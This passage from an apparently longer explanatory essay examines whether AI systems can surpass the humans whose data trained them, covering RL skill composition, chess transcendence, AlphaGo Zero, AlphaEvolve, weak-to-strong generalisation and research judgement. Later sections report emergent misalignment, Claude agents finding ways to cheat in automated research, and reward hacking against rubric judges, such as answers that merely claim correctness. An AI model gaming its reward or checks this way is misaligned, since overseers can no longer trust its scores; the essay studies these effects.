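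Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't teach the model to nest them. When the researchers added a small number of problems with two nested functions, the model improved on these and also on deeper nesting that it hadn't trained on. Ordinary next-token training on the model's own successful attempts didn't have this effect. According to a 2025 blog summary of the experiment, when both models had many attempts, the base model caught up with the trained one on the simplest problems but stayed well behind on those with three or more nested functions. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found no new skills because they used tasks the base models could already do fairly well.

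The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 − 14 + 18). A model that had learned to combine string functions did better at this game than models that hadn't, provided it already knew the basic skills the game requires. This is evidence against the familiar-combinations reading, because what the model learned about combining extended to deeper combinations and a different task. The result still fits the new-combinations reading, because the model already had all the component skills.

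Later work suggests that the model first needs some examples of combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a similar experiment with chains of small problems in an unusual kind of arithmetic. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped if the model had earlier imitated solutions to two-part chains. Without that earlier training, the model made no progress, even though it could do the individual parts. The paper notes the tension with Yuan's result.

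The difference may come from how often each model could succeed during training. Yuan's model practised on problems with two functions, which it could presumably solve occasionally, while the second experiment started with at least three parts. If a model manages each part of a chain 10% of the time, it will solve a two-part chain once in 100 attempts but a five-part chain only once in 100,000. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a consistent result. On problems with four nested string functions, accuracy never reached 3% with reinforcement learning alone. A model that first practised imitating combined solutions started at about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised this to about 50%. With an easier set of functions, the same method raised accuracy from about 48% to 61%.

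The choice of training problems also matters. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but that training on separate skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), which reuses Yuan's string functions, also finds that reinforcement learning improves performance at several depths of nesting.

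### Problems with no initial success

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, started with problems that a model couldn't solve at all. They built a test called DELTA, which includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 online game where robots carry strips of coloured tape through a factory and the player must send each robot to the right exit. One type of component removes the first colour from the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a programming language for these factories, so the model's pretraining data can't have included any programs written in it.

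In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because the model had no successes to reward.

Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit, so a program that handled seven of ten test tapes correctly would earn 0.7 instead of zero. After about 100 steps this stopped helping, and almost no programs passed every test. But a few did, which was enough for the researchers to go back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps. Then it rose suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved every problem in the test set.

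Nobody had shown the model a correct program for these puzzles, so this is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than select from what a base model readily produces. The model did get help from partial credit, which gave higher scores to programs that were closer to working. The underlying idea was also probably familiar. A factory that looks for a pattern has to track how much of the pattern has appeared so far, which is a standard exercise in computer science courses. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to use such an idea in a new language with unusual components, which is still a new combination of known skills.

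Partial credit wasn't enough on a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, where the partial scores rose a little but the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles can replace partial credit if they are of the right kind. Practising on another sort of pattern matching prepared the model for the puzzles above, but practising on puzzles of similar difficulty that treat the colours as binary numbers didn't.

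### Harder cases, new combinations and new strategies

*OMEGA* (2025), an earlier paper by Sun and another group, distinguishes three ways a problem can go beyond a model's training. Exploratory generalisation applies a known method to a harder case, such as an octagon after practice on hexagons. Compositional generalisation combines methods that the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation requires a new strategy because the familiar ones don't work well.

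After reinforcement learning, models often scored above 69% on *OMEGA*'s mathematics problems that tested a single skill. In almost all cases they failed when a problem required two of those skills together, and they still scored near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

Sun and colleagues found a different pattern in programming. They trained a model to write simulations of balls bouncing inside a container, with separate practice problems for features such as gravity, moving containers and several balls. The trained model solved 70–85% of problems at the difficulty it had practised, 50–75% one level up, 15–50% two levels up and less than 10% at the hardest level. On problems combining two features it had practised only separately, its success rate rose from near zero before training to 60–70%.

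They suggest that combining skills is easier in programming because a model can often put the code for two features side by side. A mathematics problem may require a plan in which the two methods work together. If so, how well a model combines skills depends on the subject as well as the training, and results from string functions or simulations may not carry over to mathematical proofs.

The bouncing-ball model also stayed near zero on problems meant to need a new strategy, including some with starting positions from which a ball repeats the same path for ever. It isn't obvious that these cases need a new idea, since a correct general simulation should handle them like any others. Some may just be awkward to calculate.

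These failures fit the view that reinforcement learning teaches models new combinations of skills they already have, but the experiments tested whether new strategies would appear without training that rewarded them. To find out whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to invent strategies, researchers would have to train it on many problems that each need a different strategy, then test it on problems that need strategies not used in training.

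### What has to be there first

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tried to explain why some studies find that reinforcement learning adds new abilities and others don't. They controlled every stage of training, including mid-training, which comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

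They found that a model can carry its reasoning over to a rare kind of setting only if pretraining included at least a little material of that kind. This fits the experiments with nested functions, where models went from no progress to rapid progress once a small number of examples were added. Mid-training also helped. With the same total computing power, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better than reinforcement learning alone on hard problems outside the training distribution.

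Computing power also matters, and the published comparisons use little of it. The models described here have at most 32 billion weights, and several of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. There seem to be no public comparisons of a frontier model before and after reinforcement learning at large *k*. A developer who ran 768,000 attempts per step instead of 768 would see a one-in-a-million success in about half of all steps, so a large company could train on a problem that a university could not. But a success rate of one in a billion would take another thousandfold increase. When successes are that rare, partial credit and a series of easier problems are likely to help more than additional attempts.

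## How a learner can surpass the people it learned from

The experiments on reinforcement learning compared models with their own earlier versions, not with people. The human-ceiling reading of the claim is that a model trained on human work can at best equal the people who produced it, because training rewards the model for matching its examples, including their mistakes. Researchers have found several ways past this ceiling, each of which works only under particular conditions.

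### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose 40% of the players in a database would choose the best move in some chess position, and no more than 20% would choose any other move. A model that has learned these frequencies exactly and picks moves at random in proportion to them will play the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the most common move instead, it will play the best move every time.

Developers control this with a setting called temperature (τ). The software raises each probability to the power 1/τ, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. If the best move has a probability of 40% and three others have 20% each, lowering τ to 0.5 raises the best move's probability to 57%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 99.7%.

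*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a perfect imitator can't beat its best teacher when it samples its answers at temperature 1 (τ = 1), if all the teachers answer the same mix of questions. The imitator's average score is then the average of the teachers' scores, which can't be higher than the best teacher's.

The researchers tested the effect of temperature by training transformers with 50 million weights on games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the written moves and results, not the board positions or the rules. One model learned from games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at about a 1500 level, well above any player in their training games. Lowering the temperature improved the first model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage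 points on average, but by much more in a few positions. This makes sense if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways.

The third model didn't surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. They found that players' moves varied less in the datasets with higher limits, but the measurement doesn't show whether players agreed more because they shared mistakes or because they were right more often.

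Averaging works only when mistakes are independent. If half the players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, a model that always plays the most common move will fall into the trap every time, and would do better by copying a randomly chosen player. Even when averaging works, someone in the data must already have found the right answer. Zhang and colleagues themselves write that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

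### Drawing on the right expert

Shared mistakes matter less if the people who understand a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer is always right about law and always wrong about chemistry, and a chemist is the reverse. Each would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of questions on both subjects. If each writes 90% of the text on their own subject, a model that imitates the combined text will score 90%, even at τ = 1. This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumes that all the teachers answer the same mix of questions.

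Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested both effects with simulated experts who wrote paragraphs about fictional people and places. In one experiment, each expert got only 20% of the facts right, and their mistakes were independent. A small language model trained on the writings of 100 such experts answered over 80% of questions correctly. In another, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mainly about those, and with enough experts the model was nearly perfectly accurate.

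Abreu and colleagues also tested models on questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask for an inventor's country of birth when one expert knows the town where the inventor was born and another knows which country that town is in. A model with a billion weights got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, it got over 60% right. A model can therefore know more than any one of its sources by combining them, which is compatible with the new-combinations reading but not with a human ceiling. Abreu and colleagues say their account doesn't cover the discovery of new skills.

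### Predicting what the writer didn't work out

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be harder than writing it. His first example is a list of products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. The writer of "2,021 = 43 × 47" only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model given "2,021 =" has to factor the number to predict what comes next.

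Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes down the result of an experiment after seeing it, whereas a model has to predict the result from the description. A writer may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict word by word. Even predicting a person's mistakes can require a better understanding of the subject than the person has. A model's training loss can therefore keep falling after the model becomes better than the writers, so the training objective does not set human ability as a limit.

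Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made a related argument. In the interview transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and said that a network learns some representation of the process that produced the text. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that a sufficiently capable network could then work out what a person of great insight and ability would do, even if no such person existed.

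This is extrapolation from ordinary people to a better one, and only experiments can show whether it works. The chess models weren't a test of this, because they were trained without the players' ratings. A researcher could label each game with the ratings, train a model on games by players rated up to 1500, and then ask it to play like someone rated 2000.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky claims that a language model's task is mathematically harder than being a human. A reply in the comments objects that people also have to predict things far more complicated than themselves. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, for instance, need a model of what happens in enormous numbers of particle collisions. On this view, people and language models differ in the data they predict, their architecture and the limits on their computation. Defenders of the essay answer that it was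 only about incentives, and that training still rewards better prediction beyond the human level.

The defenders are right about the incentive, and this is enough to answer the argument that a model must stop at human ability because humans wrote its training data. But training won't necessarily find an ability just because there is an incentive to. A network would probably never learn to predict the lines in the list of primes, for example, because nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two random 300-digit primes on an ordinary computer. There may also be easier ways to reduce the loss, such as learning more common phrases and facts.

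*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates the argument with the astronomer Tycho Brahe. He recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s, and Johannes Kepler later used his data to work out the laws of their motion. A model trained to predict the next entry in Brahe's journal would do better if it found those laws, even though Brahe never did.

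But it could predict well without them. Mars returns to nearly the same place in the sky every 79 years, and Babylonian astronomers used such cycles to predict planetary positions without a theory of gravity. According to a note on the same web page, models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. The page treats it as a separate question whether current architectures, training methods and data are enough for models to surpass their teachers. In a second interview with Patel, in November 2025, Sutskever sounded less confident about current systems. He suggested that models may not generalise well enough, which could explain why they do better on tests than in practical use.

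To surpass people this way, a model needs text that records more than its writers understood. It also needs a training process that can find the underlying method and doesn't stop at a shortcut.

### Learning from search and self-play

Go provides much more direct evidence. The first version of AlphaGo, made by the AI company DeepMind, first learned to predict expert players' moves and then improved through reinforcement learning. It defeated the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

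Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, explain, the program started with a randomly initialised network and repeated these steps:

1. The network looks at a position and gives a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win.
2. A search explores possible continuations, 1,600 times for each move in the first training run. At each branch it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average estimate for the positions reached through that move so far. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it.
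3. The program plays a move, favouring those that the search tried most often.
4. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner.
5. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual result.

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 60% and another move 10%. The search finds that the first move loses a group of stones a few turns later, so it spends 1,200 of its 1,600 trials on the second. Training then raises the network's probability for the second move towards 75%, its share of the trials. The next search starts from a better guess, so it can examine good continuations more thoroughly. The search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone, so the network still has a stronger player to learn from.

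Search makes the final network much stronger. On DeepMind's rating scale, a 200-point lead means a 75% chance of winning. The network was rated 3,055 when it simply played the move with the highest probability, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, and 5,185 when it used search.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest human professionals.

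The most informative comparison was with a network of the same design that had learned to predict human moves. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero defeated it within a day of starting training, so imitation produced the weaker player here. The match against AlphaGo Master is less informative about the effect of human data, because Master also used features that people had designed. Master started from human data and still became far stronger than any human, so starting that way doesn't limit a system to human ability if other training follows.

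AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard sequences of moves that professionals play in the corners of the board, and came to prefer variations that people hadn't known. It also learned some things in a different order than people do. Beginners learn early about "ladders", a kind of chase that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned about them only late in training.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues adapted the method for other games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Their program, AlphaZero, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), starting from random play. It overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours, though with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. The table gives the results of its 100-game matches after full training.

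| Game | Opponent | Wins | Draws | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero after three days' training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, so speed doesn't explain AlphaZero's win. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game-playing program could be both general and strong. The training method was general, but it produced a separate network for each game, so the chess network couldn't play Go.

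Self-play requires a simulator that follows the rules exactly, can run millions of times and gives a clear result at the end. In reinforcement learning, language models learn nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. Self-play avoids this difficulty because when a Go program plays itself, every game has a winner, and the opponent gets stronger at the same rate as the learner.

### Proposing programs and checking them

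A program can check proposed solutions to many problems in mathematics and engineering, even though these problems have no opponent to play against. In January 2024, Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator runs and scores them. The best programs go back into the model's prompt, and the model tries to improve on them.

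One of the problems is to find the largest possible cap set, which is a set of points with no three in a line, on a grid where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. Lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. In two dimensions, the grid has nine points and the largest cap set has four. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set anyone had found had 496 until FunSearch wrote a program that produced one with 512.

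A result like this is easy to check. For any two points in the set, a computer can calculate the one point that would complete a line and see whether the set contains it. With 512 points, there are only 130,816 pairs to check. Finding such a set is much harder, because there are far too many possible sets to try them all.

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, applies the same idea to larger programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system picks earlier programs from a database, has language models modify them, and runs the results through the evaluator. It adds the best correct programs to the database, while keeping some variety among them so that the search doesn't narrow to one approach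 too early.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result improves on Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. Strassen's method uses seven multiplications for 2-by-2 matrices, so applying it twice, first to blocks and then within them, takes 7 × 7 = 49 for 4-by-4 matrices. Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve found a method that uses only 48 for matrices of complex numbers. Anyone can verify it by multiplying out the formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication. Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

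The database improves during such a search, so each new prompt contains better programs than the last, even if the language model's weights don't change. The model proposes code changes that are much more likely to work than random ones, and the evaluator removes the many that fail. In pass@*k* terms, the system can use a very large *k* because it doesn't need a person to pick out the right attempt.

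This depends on a check that is both fast and reliable. A computer can run a million one-second tests in under 12 days, but a million week-long laboratory experiments, done one after another, would take over 19,000 years. If the check is unreliable, the search will keep programs that exploit its errors as well as real solutions.

A check that takes little compute to run can still take a lot of work to design. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead the system to valid solutions. People still contributed a great deal to these discoveries, although they didn't supply the answers.

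### Whether the limit disappears or moves

These results refute the general claim that no learner can surpass its teachers. Go was a favourable case, but one counterexample is enough, and AlphaGo Master learned from humans and won every game it played against professionals.

AlphaGo Zero also poses a difficulty for the view that learners surpass their teachers only by combining existing skills in new ways. It had no human strategies to recombine, so it must have found its own. Counting the legal moves as the skills it combined would not rescue the view, because everything a Go player could do is a combination of legal moves, and the view would no longer rule anything out.

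A defender of the broader claim can point out that AlphaGo Zero still learned from data (29 million games of Go) and became good only at Go. This fits Chollet's view that the source of the labels makes no fundamental difference. Later work on KataGo, another superhuman Go program that learned through self-play, gives this defence some support. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to find KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent played badly by human standards, but it won more than 97% of its games by steering KataGo into unusual positions that KataGo misjudged. Superhuman skill on the positions that arise in self-play evidently didn't guarantee competence on all legal positions.

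However, self-play covers only a tiny fraction of the positions these programs can handle. Twenty-nine million games contain perhaps six billion positions, whereas Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal ones. A program that could handle only near copies of its training positions would fail soon after the opening of most games.

The claim that training data limit an AI system's abilities still holds if "training data" includes what the system generates for itself, as with the networks that learned longer sums from their own answers. But it then doesn't imply that progress must stop where human data end. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and produced the rest of its training material by computation. Such a system is limited by the available computing power, how well its search explores, and whether the rules or evaluator measure what people want. It is also unclear whether a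 general language model could transfer such gains from one task to another, since AlphaZero needed a new network and new training for every game.

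## Skills for which there are no labelled answers

Go programs learned to plan far ahead because every game ends with a result that the rules decide. A scientist who chooses a research topic, or a company that chooses a strategy, gets no such result. The outcome may take years, and it depends on luck, money and other people's work as well as on the choice. Someone who believes that training data limits AI abilities can therefore accept the success of game-playing programs and still expect AI systems to stay weak at strategy, long-range planning and research judgement. *rTaste* (2026), a test of AI research agents, describes research judgement as knowing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before anyone knows the outcome.

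### Why research judgement is hard to isolate

Suppose one researcher picks projects that succeed 40% of the time, and another picks projects that succeed 30% of the time. We would need to watch about 350 projects from each to tell them apart with the usual statistical confidence. At one project a year, that takes 350 years, whereas a program can check 350 sums in a fraction of a second. We also never find out how the projects they turned down would have gone. So nobody has a reliable score for judgement that reinforcement learning could use. Rewarding the success of whole projects would reward programming, writing and luck as well as judgement.

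Measuring judgement separately is difficult for a different reason. If a model picks a poor project, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but not use it because of the prompt or the software around it. Getting a model to show a skill it already has is called elicitation. *SWE-RL* (2025) gives an example from ordinary programming. A Llama model with 70 billion weights repaired 5.4% of a set of software bugs on its first attempt, when only 12.2% of its edits were in the required format. The researchers then took 20 attempts per bug, threw out those in the wrong format and kept the most common answer. The model now repaired 16.6%, so the first score had missed most of the bugs it could repair.

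Elicitation can prove that a skill is present, but a failed attempt can't prove that it is absent. Researchers can at least use tests to check whether they have succeeded when the skill involves software bugs, but they often don't know the right answer themselves when it is research judgement.

### Transfer from mathematics and programming

Training on problems with checkable answers may also improve judgement, in which case developers don't need to train judgement directly. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested how far training on mathematics improves other abilities. They trained one base model with 14 billion weights on mathematics problems in two ways: supervised training on a larger model's correct solutions, and reinforcement learning with rewards for right answers. The table gives percentage scores on some of their tests.

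| Test | Base model | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The two methods did about equally well in mathematics, but supervised training made the model worse at programming and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that supervised training changed the model's word choices much more than reinforcement learning did, and many of the affected words were irrelevant to the task. Reinforcement learning mainly affected logical words such as "but" and "so". This makes sense because reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, which are already close to how it writes.

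Both methods raised the planning score about sixfold without using any planning problems, so the base model probably had much of the skill already but failed to give usable answers. If so, the gain is less impressive than it looks, because the mathematics training elicited the skill rather than creating it.

*SWE-RL* studies transfer in the other direction. It used reinforcement learning to train the Llama model to repair software, rewarding edits that resembled those of human developers, and then tested the model on five other kinds of task. It reports improvement across these tasks, but the gains were uneven. The model's scores for working out what a short program does rose from about 61% to between 72% and 76%, and its score for writing short functions rose from 76.2% to 79.9%. Its score for using software libraries didn't change, and its general knowledge score rose by only 0.3 points.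 Its mathematics score rose by 10.5 points under strict marking, but by only 2.8 when answers in another format also counted.

Training carries over from one checkable subject to another, especially to tasks that need similar step-by-step reasoning. But the tests behind this finding all have answer keys. Nobody has a comparable way to score research judgement, so researchers can't show that the gains extend to it.

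There is some evidence that training on one task can change how a model answers questions without a right answer, but it comes from an unwanted effect. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the model became broadly misaligned, meaning that its answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and social views conflicted with what its developers wanted. Other researchers have since produced this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

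Narrow training can therefore change how a model behaves on subjects that the training never mentions, but a general change of attitude is not a new skill. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect varied between questions. The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. This suggests that the change spreads along connections the model had already learned. In that case, narrow training would help with judgement only if pretraining had already supplied much of it.

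### Learning from a weaker teacher

Another possibility is to train on poor labels. People's verdicts on research ideas are often wrong, but a model that learned from them might still become better than the people who gave them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by having small models label data for large ones. They compared three scores on each task: the small teacher's, the large student's after training on the teacher's labels, and the student's after training on correct labels, which they treated as its ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is

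(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

For example, if the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

With teachers at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would copy the teacher's errors too, but larger students copied fewer of them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can already do the task after pretraining, and that the labels mainly specify which task to do. They then added a term to the training loss that encourages the student to keep its own confident answers when they differ from the teacher's. For the smallest teacher and largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

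On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when the teacher was only slightly weaker, and close to nothing when it was much weaker. The results were worst for reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap there, which matters here because reward modelling is the task most like judgement. The researchers also warn that their students' pretraining data included examples of human-level performance. A model learning judgement better than any person's would have no such examples.

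Later work has done much better on this measure. In 2026 two researchers at Anthropic spent seven days improving known methods on a pair of small Qwen models and recovered 23% of the gap. A team of Claude agents then continued for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%. But according to The Decoder, the improvement vanished in production. The task also had a clear score, because the agents could measure the gap after each attempt. Anthropic's technical report says that automated research on such problems is already practical, and that the agents also found unexpected ways to cheat.

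A newer method teaches a larger model only what a smaller one learned from reinforcement learning. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the small model before and after this training. For each token the larger model writes, it receives a reward of log(*p*_after / *p*_before), where *p* is the probability the small model gives that token. If the probability was 10% before training and 20% after, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The larger model can improve even though its teacher is weaker, because it learns from how training changed the teacher's probabilities and doesn't copy its answers. The method still needs a separate reward to train the small model first.

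Progress of this kind also seems to level off. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) found that students guided only by a weak teacher's changes could surpass the teacher but levelled off near its performance. Students went well beyond the teacher when a verifier also rewarded right answers. Skills such as research judgement have no verifier, so they can only be trained with the teacher's guidance, where gains level off.

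### Learning from easier cases

Some judgements are easy to label, such as whether a one-day experiment worked, because the result is known within a day. A model might practise on many of these and then apply the skill to longer projects. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used ordinary questions to test whether easy examples help models with hard problems. In one test, they gave a model arithmetic problems that take two or three steps and then tested it on problems that take six to eleven. Compared with giving no examples, easy examples usually gave 70–100% of the improvement that hard examples gave.

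In many of these tests, the prompt contained only eight or ten examples, too few to teach the model college physics. Hase and colleagues think that the examples draw out knowledge from pretraining, regardless of how hard the examples are. They also found signs that the examples help less when the gap in difficulty between them and the test questions is large.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are less optimistic. They rated the difficulty of questions by how thousands of language models had done on them, sorted each of six datasets into ten levels, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most at neighbouring levels and sometimes made performance worse at distant ones. Their ratings barely agreed with human measures such as school grade, so the gap between easy and hard questions in the earlier experiments may have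 been smaller for the models than for people. This is only a partial explanation for the different findings, since Hase and colleagues also used one measure based on a model's performance, and it gave results similar to those from their human measures.

The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues used supervised training. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that plain supervised training on easy cases did not improve performance on hard ones, but several other methods did, and reinforcement learning did best. Applying the same procedure to a problem in a different form was harder for the model than handling larger problems in the same form. Moving from one-day experiments to a research programme involves both kinds of change, because the work is longer and also requires decisions that a one-day experiment never raises, such as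 when to give up.

### Substitutes for the missing label

Researchers have tried to turn research judgement into something they can score. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas would do better on a particular benchmark. After training, models with 8 billion weights outperformed frontier models at this task and did reasonably well on benchmarks from other fields. The labels came from real results, since someone had tried both ideas. But much of the judgement lies in choosing the ideas and the benchmark, which a person had already done.

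Citations cover a wider range of decisions but are a less direct measure. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict which papers would be cited more. The model's predictions also held up on papers from later years and from fields it hadn't trained on, and the gains remained when the researchers compared papers with similar authors, dates and topics. This is good evidence that a model can learn what a research community values. A community can be wrong, though, and citation counts leave out projects that people abandoned before publishing.

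*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write research proposals using only literature available by 2025, then compared the proposals with the work that researchers published in 2026. The models reached about 26% of the human level at matching the papers cited and 18% at matching the ideas. They chose the same problems and general methods as the researchers but rarely the same concrete plans. A low score might reflect poor judgement, but an original idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would also score badly, so the test can't identify judgement that is better than the research community's.

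Agents also seem to be poor judges of their own proposals. In *rTaste*, agents proposed experiments that needed few resources to test a new idea, and predicted the results. Their predictions were more accurate than a simple base rate, but reading and searching for information didn't measurably improve them. *rTaste* found no evidence that an agent's preferred experiment was better than the first one it wrote down.

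### Raising the score without the skill

A more general substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet, each worth a number of points. Another language model, the judge, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the fraction of the total points that the answer earns. A rubric for research plans might give 5 points for saying which result would refute the hypothesis, 3 for a control group and 2 for a realistic budget. A plan that meets only the first two criteria would get a reward of 0.8.

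*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Suppose a judge scores a sound plan at its true quality, 0.7. A longer, more confident plan has a true quality of 0.6, but the judge's bias towards length and confidence adds 0.2, so it scores 0.8. Training then makes plans like the second one more likely. Raising the score by exploiting such errors is called reward hacking.

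Some of the tricks are simple. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge could give high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which applies rubrics to research plans, tells the model not to praise its own plan.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of an improvement is real. They trained a model with 7 billion weights to answer medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three frontier models check the judge's decisions. At intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. It stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge.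 A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved up to step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, even though the weak judge's scores kept rising. A judge that is simply too generous wouldn't produce this pattern because, as *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out, a fixed bias adds the same amount throughout training and can't make one measure rise while the other falls.

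The rubrics were incomplete, so a better judge didn't solve the problem. When the three frontier models used the rubrics, they preferred the answers of the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or other faults. It's harder to list every way an answer could go wrong than to list what a good one contains.

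Mahmoud and colleagues didn't have human experts compare the complete answers, and they trained each model only once. Still, their results make rubrics look risky for research judgement in particular, because much of that skill is knowing what to leave out, such as an experiment that can't settle the question.

### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the most realistic test of research judgement so far, in which agents carried out whole projects. The projects addressed the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about how the personas that language models can adopt are structured and how to control them, and the other was about how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model normally handles. For each question,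 an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and separate funds for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers.

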